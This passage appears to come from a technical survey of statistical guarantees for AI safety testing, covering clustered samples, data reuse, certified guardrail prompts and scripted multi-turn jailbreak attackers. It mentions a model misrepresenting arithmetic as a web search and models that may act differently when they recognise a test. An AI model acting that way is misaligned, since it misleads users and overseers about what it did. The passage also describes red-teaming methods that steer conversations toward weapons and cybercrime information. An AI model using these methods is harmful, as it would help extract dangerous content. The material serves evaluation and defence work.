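This is an upper limit on the probability that a random prompt produces at least one failure in ten outputs. The probability p that a single output fails cannot exceed the probability that at least one of ten fails, so p is also below 0.99%.

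No smaller limit would be valid for every model. A model that always fails on 0.99% of prompts and never on the rest has a 5% chance of passing this test, and the nine extra outputs per prompt don't lower that chance. To claim a limit of 0.1% without assuming how failures are spread across prompts, the developer still needs 2,995 different prompts.

If some outputs fail, the tester can apply the Clopper-Pearson method to the number of failing prompts, but the resulting upper limit can be high. Three failing prompts out of 300 give a limit of about 2.6%, even if each had only one bad output in ten. The tester can instead decide beforehand to use one randomly chosen output per prompt, which gives 300 independent draws for bounding p.

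The independent unit may also need to be larger than a single prompt. If the 300 prompts came from 30 randomly chosen templates, the template is the unit, and a test with no failures supports an upper limit of only 9.5% on the failure rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all of their outputs. In one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

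### Standard errors and small samples

Most research on clustering in model evaluation concerns benchmarks where models fail often, so the data do contain information about the correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions in one cluster, s̄ is the average score on the whole benchmark, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model does well on some passages and badly on others, s_i − s̄ and s_j − s̄ tend to have the same sign, which makes the sum positive. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, 3.05 times the 0.44 given by the ordinary formula. The questions therefore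 give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on math questions translated into several languages and 1.10 on another reading test. When no draw fails, every deviation from s̄ is zero, and so is the clustered standard error.

Bowyer and colleagues tested whether intervals built from these standard errors work on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. The 92.5% figure reported earlier came from their simulations with independent questions. They also simulated clusters of questions whose success rates varied around the model's overall rate. On small datasets, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level. Only a Bayesian method that modeled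 the clusters was accurate at all sizes, but it had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of variation that had generated the data.

Qiu observed the problem with real model outputs. When 100 math problems came from 100 templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score in 99% of repeated samples. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, coverage fell to 51%. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates raised it to 85%, but resampling whole repositories gave only 53% for coding tasks from two repositories and 0% for tasks from one, where every resample was the same. Estimating ρ on separate data and widening the intervals accordingly brought coverage for math to between 93% and 98%. But with ten templates, the widened intervals for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds contained the true value only 76% of the time.

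### Practice in 2026

Software for clustered evaluations is now easy to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* describes a cluster setting for confidence intervals in its Inspect framework. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a library that resamples whole clusters, and the job site Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) describes resampling inputs together with all their outputs. Resampling does not help when a safety test finds no failures, because every resample also has no failures and the interval has zero width.

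Some researchers use the number of distinct prompts, rather than the number of outputs, as their sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0 and found almost no variation between runs. It therefore uses 225 as its sample size, since counting all 6,750 runs would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Developers are less careful in their safety reports. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures and found that none reported the dependence between outputs. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, for example, reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers cannot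 work out the failure rate per response. On one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad, which suggests strong clustering.

### What extra outputs are good for

Nine more outputs per prompt do not lower the guaranteed limit on p, but they help to find prompts on which the model fails only some of the time. A prompt with a failure rate of 10% yields a clean output 90% of the time, but ten clean outputs in a row only 35% of the time. After a clean test of 300 prompts with one output each, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 9.9% of prompts have failure rates of 10% or more. With ten clean outputs each, that limit drops to 1.5%.

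New prompts are still the better choice if they are no harder to get than new outputs. With 3,000 prompts and one clean output each, the limit on the same share of prompts is 1.0%, and the limit on p is 0.1%. Repetition makes more sense when prompts are scarce, for instance because experts have to write them. Its benefit for the average score soon levels off. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

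Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is also necessary when its own failure rate matters, as it does when users can resend the same request many times.

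## A test fixed in advance: what happens when evaluators reuse their data

Suppose the judge had flagged four of the developer's 3,000 outputs. The upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.30%, too high for the claim the developer wants to make. The developer patches the model, reruns the same 3,000 prompts, finds no failures, and reports a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The second count is accurate but does not support the 0.1% limit.

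The clean-test formula works because a model that fails at least 0.1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing 3,000 draws. The patched model's chance is much higher because the developer designed the patch around these prompts. If the patch only makes the system refuse the four failing prompts, and each prompt either always fails or never does, the second run is certain to be clean, however often the model fails on prompts outside the sample. The four prompts make up a negligible share of traffic, so a fresh sample of 3,000 would on average contain about as many failures as before the patch.

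A better patch might remove the underlying cause and lower the failure rate everywhere. The second run would be clean in that case too, so the developer cannot use it to determine which kind of patch this is. The second run does show whether the patch broke anything on the 2,996 prompts that passed before. If the patch can only turn answers into refusals, it cannot raise the failure rate, so the first test's limit of 0.30% still holds for the patched model, but the developer needs new prompts to claim a lower limit.

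### Choosing among candidates listed in advance

Reuse is easiest to correct for when the developer lists all the candidates before the test. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 output filters on the same 3,000 outputs and deploys one that lets no failures through. If every filter leaves a failure rate of 0.2%, each has a 0.25% chance of showing no failures, so on average two or three will pass by luck. A claim that the deployed filter's failure rate is below 0.1% would be false whichever one the developer chose.

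The correction uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. With K candidates, the tester allows each one an error probability of δ/K, so that the total stays below δ. The limit for a clean test becomes

p < ln(K/δ)/n

For 1,000 filters and 3,000 draws, this limit is 0.33%, compared with 0.10% for a single filter. It holds however much the filters' failures overlap, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap a lot. The limit rises slowly with the number of filters, K, because it depends on the logarithm of K, so even a million filters would give a limit of 0.56%. To claim a limit of 0.1% for the best of 1,000 filters, the developer needs about 9,900 clean draws instead of 2,995.

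K must cover every filter the developer might have deployed after a good result, including those that did badly and never appear in the report.

### When later candidates depend on earlier results

In practice, developers test one filter, look at what went wrong, and write the next. After 20 rounds they have tested only 20 filters, but K = 20 may be too low, because a different sample of prompts could have led them to write different filters, and the union bound has to cover those too.

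That number depends on how much the developer learns from each test. Suppose a colleague runs the tests and says only whether each result was clean, and the developer stops at the first clean one. Until then, every answer is "not clean", so the test data don't influence which filter comes next. K = 20 is then correct and gives a limit of 0.20%. If the developer continues after either answer, the next filter can depend on the sequence of answers so far. Up to about a million filters could then arise in 20 rounds, which raises the limit to 0.56%. A developer who reads the failing prompts learns so much about the sample that this kind of counting gives no useful limit.

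*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that if everything the analyst has learned from the data fits into k bits, the chance of error on the next question is at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, examines how large the errors from reusing data can become. Its simplest example has n data points with d attributes each, and every attribute is random noise with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

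1. The analyst asks for the average of each attribute. Each average misses zero by about 0.8/√n, some above and some below.
2. The analyst adds the attributes into one score, reversing the sign of those with a negative average, and rescales the score to a standard deviation of 1.
3. All the small errors now point in the same direction. The score's average in the data is about 0.8·√(d/n), although its true mean is zero.

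With 3,000 data points and 300 attributes, the score's average is about 0.25. The average of a score chosen beforehand would typically differ from zero by about 0.015. The error under this naive reuse grows with the square root of the number of questions, even though only the last question depended on earlier answers. If the analyst had fixed all the questions in advance, the largest error would have grown only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

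Adding random noise to the answers slows this growth. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record. The noise hides the influence of each data point, so the analyst cannot tailor the next question closely to chance features of the sample. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for a given accuracy, the data needed to answer m adaptive questions grows roughly as √m if the answers are noisy. It can grow as m if the answers are exact averages, and it grows only as log m if the questions are fixed in advance.

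### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use a training set freely but can access a second set, the holdout, only through the algorithm.

1. The analyst submits a question, such as the share of outputs on which a given filter fails.
2. Thresholdout computes the answer on both sets and compares the gap between them with a threshold, to which it has added some noise.
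3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training-set answer. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Most questions therefore reveal very little about the holdout. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them expose a large gap.

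Their synthetic experiment used 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. No classifier can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, selected the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and built a classifier that combined their votes. Over 100 repetitions, its average accuracy on the ordinary holdout was more than 63%. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

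An error of four percentage points is acceptable for a classifier that might be 50% or 63% accurate, but it is 40 times the failure rate that the developer wants to exclude. With the theorem's constants, the proven guarantee also requires about 1.4 million holdout examples to answer 100 questions to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, even if the budget allows for only one large gap. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. For a limit near 0.1%, collecting a few thousand new prompts is usually much easier.

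### How much reuse misleads in practice

These results describe what can happen, but ordinary benchmark reuse has often done less damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting, meaning that few participants' models were tuned to accidents of the test set. In 2015, before that analysis, Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting. On new test sets built for two widely used image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% for ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

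Bertran and colleagues tested AI research agents on eight machine learning tasks. The agents made up to several hundred attempts at training a model and received a validation score after each one. Scores on data the agents never saw stayed close to the validation scores. Agents did at least as well when they were told only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. With feedback this limited, counting the possible feedback histories gives a bound on the error in the validation scores. For 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 attempts, the bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement.

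The outcome was different when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. A developer who reads failing prompts and patches them is closer to this condition, because the patch is based on the test examples.

Detailed feedback also makes reuse riskier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that randomly sent each question to one of two models. They then used the feedback to combine these into a final system. When the benchmark revealed an overall score only when it set a new record, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. When the benchmark revealed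 task-by-task scores for every system that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, this happened in 95% of trials. A safety test that reports separate failure rates for many kinds of harm gives developers similarly detailed feedback. Allouah and Duchi's attacks were deliberate, and they leave open how often normal development causes the same problem.

Even mild overfitting matters when the claimed rate is small. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly modify a classification program. In each of 200 rounds, they tested up to eight changes on the same 2,000 examples and kept the best. Over 30 runs, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. The reused test overstated the final gain of seven percentage points by 0.43 points on average. An error of that size hardly affects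 a comparison of classifiers, but it is more than four times the developer's limit of 0.1%.

Sun and colleagues avoided the false improvements by telling the model only which change, if any, had won each round, and by dividing the permitted error among all possible histories of wins. None of the roughly 100 changes accepted under this rule was a false improvement, and the final gain was almost the same.

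### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester can also go wrong without reusing any draws. Suppose a model fails exactly 0.1% of the time and the tester wants to report a rate below 0.1%. The tester takes 2,995 draws, which is enough for an upper limit of 0.1% if none fails. If one fails, the tester continues to about 4,740 draws, which is enough if there is still only one failure, and so on. Each limit would be valid if the tester had chosen that sample size beforehand.

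| Draws so far | Failures allowed | Chance of first making the false claim here | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| about 4,740 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| about 6,290 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| about 7,750 | 3 | 1.4% | 10.8% |

After four looks, the chance of a false report is more than twice the promised 5%. It keeps rising with every further look, and a tester who never stopped would eventually publish a false limit, though this could take an enormous number of draws.

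A tester can stop at the first failure without raising the error rate, as long as they then make no claim. For example, the rule "take 2,995 draws, give up at the first failure, and report only a clean test" keeps the error at 5%. A tester who wants four looks at the data can divide the 5% equally among them, which raises the number of clean draws needed at the first look from 2,995 to 4,380. Confidence sequences, which a later section covers, allow any number of looks.

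### Guardrail prompts certified on separate data

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (November 2026), Jawad, Landeau and colleagues apply these corrections to a working guardrail, a safety filter that blocks or allows what goes into or comes out of a language model. They build it by giving a general-purpose model a system prompt that tells it what to block, and they look for the prompt that allows the most harmless traffic while missing no more than a chosen share of attacks.

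The simpler method, CPS, uses separate data for writing prompts and certifying them. An automatic optimizer writes 20 prompts using 20% of the examples. CPS uses another 60% to certify the prompts and the last 20% for a final check. It computes a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on each prompt's missed-attack rate. The total error allowed is 10%, which the union bound, or Bonferroni correction, divides equally among the 20 limits, so each gets 0.5%. Among the prompts whose limit is below the target, CPS picks the one that allows the largest number of harmless examples.

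The correction makes certification noticeably harder on small datasets. The Deepset collection of prompt injections, inputs that try to override a model's instructions, provides 149 attacks for certification. To certify a missed-attack rate below 10%, a prompt may miss at most five of them, compared with nine if the developers had written only one prompt. The 12 prompt-injection settings combined two models, two datasets and three targets. In four of them, CPS could not certify any prompt.

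The second method, CRISP, uses certification results to write better prompts, so it needs protection against adaptive reuse. It uses Guess-and-Check, a relative of Thresholdout, which computes an upper limit from the training data and checks it against the certification data. If the training limit is more cautious than the certification result, Guess-and-Check returns it and reveals only that the check succeeded. Otherwise it returns a rounded estimate and tightens the requirements for later checks. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings. With GPT-5.4 mini and a target of 10%, where CPS had certified nothing, CRISP's prompts missed 1% of test attacks on one dataset and 4% on the other.

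Every prompt that either method certified met its target on the final test data. Jawad and colleagues also repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of one dataset with targets of 20% and 30%. It certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 met their targets, although the guarantee permits errors in 10% of runs. The final test examples came from the same datasets as the certification examples, so these results support the statistical guarantee but provide little evidence about new kinds of attack. Jawad and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't cover changes in the mix of attacks or attackers who adapt.

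The certified targets are also far above 0.1%. To certify a 0.1% rate for the best of 20 prompts with the same 10% error, CPS would need about 5,300 attacks and a prompt that blocked all of them.

### Judges certified on their own training data

Lamb and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, fine-tune a judge on labeled examples and compute its guarantee from the same examples. They can reuse the examples because PAC-Bayes bounds hold for all candidate judges at once, with a larger allowance for error for judges that take longer to describe.

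The union bound treats K candidates equally and adds a ln K term for each. Lamb and colleagues instead give each possible judge a weight that halves with each extra bit in its description. The base model is fixed, so the description covers only the changes made by fine-tuning. A developer who tries several configurations and keeps the best must add enough bits to the description to record the choice, one bit for two options and three for five.

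Ordinary fine-tuning changes too many numbers for this to work. Standard LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a small part of a model, needed 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe its changes on BeaverTails, the benchmark behind the 17% to 23% guarantees reported earlier. The resulting bound was 100%, which rules nothing out. The paper's most compact method, LoRA-GT, can describe the changes to an 8-billion-parameter judge in 80 bits. It made more mistakes on test data than standard LoRA (2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more on BeaverTails), but it always gave the tightest guarantee.

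The amount the formula adds for an 80-bit description depends on the number of examples. For a judge that is wrong on 16% of its training examples, it adds less than one percentage point to that rate with BeaverTails' 300,567 examples, but about 19 points with the 792 examples in Egida, a smaller benchmark. The high limits on BeaverTails therefore come mostly from the judges' actual mistakes, and more data would hardly lower the limits.

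The proof requires that the base model does not depend on the certification examples. This is hard to verify for a public benchmark, which the base model's developers may have used in training. The guarantee also assumes, as described earlier, that deployment matches certification, so the developer has to compute a new guarantee after any change to the model being judged or its prompts.

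## Choosing the prompt distribution, including scripted attackers

The developer's 0.1% limit applies to past user traffic, because the 3,000 prompts came from that traffic. The same model can have a very different failure rate on other prompts. Since p is the average of r(x) weighted by P, a tester who shifts weight towards prompts the model handles badly raises p without changing the model. A tester who can choose any P can give p any value between the lowest and highest r(x).

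Past traffic suits questions about ordinary use, but it is a poor source of rare, dangerous requests. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a serious crime, and the model always complies with these requests but never fails on other prompts. Its failure rate on traffic is 0.01%, and it gets through 3,000 draws without a failure 74% of the time. To show from ordinary traffic that the model fails on fewer than 1% of such requests, the developer would have to show that p is below one in a million, which takes about 3 million clean draws. If the developer drew directly from such requests, 299 clean draws would be enough. Because traffic logs contain so few of them, testers also use benchmarks, prompts that a model generates, and programs that assemble prompts, each of which gives a certificate for a different P.

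### Benchmarks and the questions they stand for

A benchmark result applies to the average of r(x) over a fixed list of prompts, such as the safety team's handwritten list, but readers usually want to know about similar prompts too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

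Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions with ten answers to each, and the variance is 0.15 between questions and 0.06 between answers to the same question. The estimate of benchmark accuracy is affected only by variation between answers, so its standard error is √(0.06/2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions were chosen, so its standard error is √(0.15/200 + 0.06/2,000), or 2.8 points.

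Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three capability benchmarks. On one of them, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. The team also fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, which gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but relied on extra assumptions.

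Intervals for generalized accuracy assume the questions are a random sample from a wider population, but benchmark authors rarely draw one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that authors often took tasks from existing data without making sure the tasks represented what the benchmark was supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from the same review that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling (using whatever items are easy to get). Error bars measure the variation from random sampling, so they can't correct for a biased choice of questions.

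### Replaying past traffic

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this problem by sampling user turns uniformly from a log, so a conversation with 50 user turns is 50 times as likely to contribute a draw as a conversation with one. An older model wrote the earlier answers in each conversation, so the users were reacting to that model's behavior. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

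Real conversations have another advantage over handwritten tests, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation, it labeled as evaluations 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic, and at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations.

OpenAI reports that the predicted and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least that factor between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in seven of the 13. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, which was that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The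 simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but the preregistered test showed no overall advantage.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap. If the forecast had come from 200,000 simulated turns, for example, the 95% upper limit would have been below five per 100,000. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A bound computed from the simulated draws would have been valid only for the simulation, not for ChatGPT.

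OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The clean-test formula gives a similar figure. The researchers checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts on about 700,000 turns, and a count of zero in a sample of that size would give an upper limit of one in 234,000.

Detecting a kind of misbehavior that nobody has defined in advance takes more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that their automated audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They divided a 5% error probability among the ten. To be confident of catching a new kind, they need it to occur about once in 35,000 turns, or an average of 20 times per sample. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind. OpenAI still recommends adversarial testing for rarer dangers, and warns that past traffic may stop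 being representative when a product or its users change.

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from the public WildChat collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 64% of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted from the WildChat runs which one would misbehave less, where guessing would be right in 50%.

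### Prompts from another model

A tester with no suitable traffic can ask a language model to write the prompts. If the tester keeps the model and its instructions fixed and opens a new session for every prompt, the prompts are i.i.d. and the usual bounds apply. However, nobody can write down the distribution P that the model produces, and P changes whenever the provider updates the model.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a small language model to define an exactly specified distribution of prompts. They draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed formula turns these into a string of 40 tokens from the small model's vocabulary. They send the string to the model under test and measure how often the response runs to 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing power, and how often it degenerates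 into repetition.

When the same small model supplied the strings, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters produced overlong responses 0.4% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did so every time. Replacing the small model changed the rates by up to a factor of about 100. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano produced overlong responses to 54.5% of the strings built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of those built from the small Qwen model's. For a Mistral model, the same switch raised the rate from 1.9% to 9.0%. Eshra and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt distribution changes the quantity being measured, and that a model has no underlying failure rate independent of that distribution. They present their figures for comparing models under a common P, not for estimating how often the problem occurs in practice.

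Their method can also estimate rates that would take many more draws to measure directly. It starts with 1,000 random strings, keeps the 100 that caused the longest responses, generates variations on them that cause responses at least as long, and then repeats the selection. Each selection keeps about a tenth of the remaining probability. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three selections and a final share of 33.5% gave 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%, after 3,700 runs. This estimate has no PAC bound because the later strings are variations on earlier ones and so are not independent. In the four settings where the researchers also sampled directly, the average estimate fell within the direct sample's 95% interval.

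### A distribution written as a program

Lumos, a programming language that Chaudhary and colleagues designed for this purpose, makes the distribution explicit in another way. A Lumos program opens with a command that sets the permitted error, the number of draws and the type of confidence interval. The next statements make random choices, build a prompt and send it to the model. The last command returns the judge's verdict. Each run is one draw, and readers can see what P is by reading the program.

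One of their programs tests whether a model that interprets images can tell when a car has to brake in heavy rain:

1. It chooses at random between a road with a barrier ahead and an empty road.
2. It passes the choice to a driving simulator, which renders the scene in heavy rain.
3. It shows the model the image and asks whether the car needs to stop.
4. It compares the answer with the correct one, which it knows from step 1.

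Every run begins from the same state. Steps within a run can depend on each other, but nothing may pass from one run to the next. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore set two conditions for outside tools, including the judge. A tool must keep no memory between runs, which rules out a judge that still has the previous conversation in its context. It must also respond to the same input with the same probabilities throughout the test, so the judge can't be updated halfway through.

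Six driving programs were each sampled 200 times. When a small Qwen model was asked whether a right turn was possible, the correct answer was always yes. The model was correct 83.2% of the time in clear weather (95% interval 78% to 88%), but only 6.0% of the time in heavy rain (3% to 10%), because it kept rejecting safe turns. If a developer combined the two programs into a single distribution of right turns, the observed rates imply that the model would fail about 25% of the time if one scene in ten were rainy and about 55% if half were. On the braking question, the model did better in rain, where the interval for its accuracy was 79% to 90%, compared with 49% to 61% in clear weather.

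The outcome of a draw can also be a number. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, Chaudhary and colleagues ran BEAVER, the tree search described earlier, on 50 random prompts per program and averaged the limits it returned. The result bounds the average probability of a leak, whereas the earlier BEAVER experiment bounded the share of risky prompts. They found with 95% confidence that a small Qwen model had, on average, at least a 24% chance of revealing an address under these adversarial prompts.

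### A scripted attacker that reacts to refusals

A program can also play the attacker. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) certifies how often scripted conversations extract dangerous information. Its framework, C3LLM, covers 28 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. Each scenario has a harmful target request, which the script never has to make directly.

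For each scenario, three language models wrote questions related to the target but less harmful, and the researchers kept 100. They arranged these in a graph, linking two questions if their similarity in meaning was between 0.4 and 0.8 on a standard measure where 1 means identical, so linked questions are related but not near-copies. A conversation is a walk through five different questions in this graph, and the model sees the whole conversation so far at each answer.

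In the version that reacts to refusals, the first question is random. After that, the walk favors questions closer to the target if the model answers and questions farther away if it refuses. Neighbors in the favored direction have a weight of 2.5 and the others a weight of 1. Suppose the current question has three unused neighbors closer to the target and five farther away. After an answer, the total weights are 7.5 and 5, so the walk moves closer with probability 60%. After a refusal, they are 3 and 12.5, and the probability falls to 19%.

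GPT-4o judges the responses, and the conversation counts as a failure if any of the five reveals the target information. The whole conversation is one draw. Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations for each scenario and type of script and computed 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. Besides the reactive walk, they tried a walk that always ends on a question close to the target, a walk with no such constraint, and a script that picks five unconnected questions at random. The random script also puts a jailbreak in front of each question with a probability of 20%. For three of the four scripts, these are the median limits over the 40 cybercrime scenarios:

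| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Walk ending near the target | Walk reacting to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7% | 0% to 11% | 0% to 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 20% to 47% | 20% to 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% to 31% | 31% to 60% | 32% to 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% to 66% | 43% to 72% | 39% to 68% |
| Mistral Large | 65% to 89% | 53% to 81% | 57% to 83% |
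| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 54% to 81% | 54% to 81% |

The paper's headline figure, a certified lower limit of more than 70% for the worst model, is DeepSeek-R1's 72%. It comes from the random script with jailbreaks, which does not react to the model. It is a median over 40 distributions, so the limit was higher for some scenarios and lower for others. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the figures do not describe the models these companies offered at the end of 2026.

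No single script was the most effective against every model. In the cybercrime scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 failed much more often on the connected walks than on random questions with jailbreaks, while the reverse was true for DeepSeek-R1. The choice of script can also change how models compare. In the chemical and biological scenarios, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the same median interval under the random script, 55% to 82%. Under the reactive walk, the median interval was 45% to 74% for Mistral Large and 21% to 49% for DeepSeek-R1.

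Wang and colleagues found that models often refused a harmful question on its own but answered it after several others, even unrelated ones. Reacting to refusals seems to have added little in the cybercrime scenarios, since the walk that only ended near the target did about as well as the reactive walk. That is weak evidence about adaptive attackers in general, because the reactive walk can only choose among 100 prepared questions and responds to a refusal by swapping two weights. A person could reword the question or try a completely different approach.

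Fifty sampled conversations are enough to show that a model is dangerous but far too few to show that it is safe. The best result any model in the table could have achieved was no failures in 50 conversations, and even then the upper end of the confidence interval for its failure rate would be 7.1%.

### Adaptation within a draw and between draws

The reactive walk picks prompts in response to outputs, which seems to contradict the sixth premise, that nobody does so. The Clopper-Pearson interval is nevertheless valid, because all the reacting takes place within a draw. Write π for the attacker's strategy, a rule that gives the probability of each next prompt after any conversation so far, and M for the model. The probability of a conversation with prompts x₁, x₂, … and responses y₁, y₂, … is

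π(x₁) · M(y₁ | x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · M(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) · …

As long as π and M stay fixed, this product is a single probability law over whole conversations. The second prompt depends on the first response, but the rule for choosing it is the same in every conversation. If the tester starts each conversation afresh, the conversations are i.i.d., and each fails with probability p(π). The chance that n conversations all pass is (1 − p(π))^n, as for single prompts.

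The strategy can be much more complex than a weighted walk. Wang and colleagues point out that a second language model could rewrite each question based on the conversation, provided that the tester treats that model as part of the attack. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) describes a test of this kind for agents that choose software tools from a list. In each round, a language model proposes new tools to distract the agent, based on the agent's last choice. One draw is the whole sequence of rounds. For all four agents tested, under each of five kinds of distraction, the upper limit on the agent's success rate was below the lower limit for the same task without distractions.

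The bound fails if the attacker uses what it learned in one conversation to open the next, because the later conversation then has a different distribution. The tester can restore i.i.d. draws by counting a larger unit as one draw, as with agents' episodes. If the attacker's memory is cleared after every 50 conversations, each block of 50 is one draw, and if it is never cleared, the entire test is one draw.

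The correction for choosing the best of several filters also applies to scripts. Someone who runs four scripts and publishes only the highest lower limit has to divide the permitted error among all four.

A valid upper limit on p(π) applies only to the strategy π. Against the imaginary model that always fails on one prompt in 1,000, a script that asks five random questions succeeds in only about 0.5% of conversations, while an attacker who knows one of the bad prompts always succeeds. A lower limit also applies to the best available attack, because an attacker who is free to use any strategy can always run the published script. If that script succeeds at least 54% of the time, so does the best available attack. A certificate can therefore show that a model is unsafe against skilled attackers, but Nova Premier's upper limit of 7% against the reactive walk does not limit how often a different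 attack could succeed.

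## From a rate per attempt to a failure over many attempts

Suppose the developer did everything right: the draws were independent, nobody reused them, and past traffic was the correct source of prompts. The deployed model can still fail every day. If its failure rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in N independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^N

This is 9.5% for 100 draws, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000.

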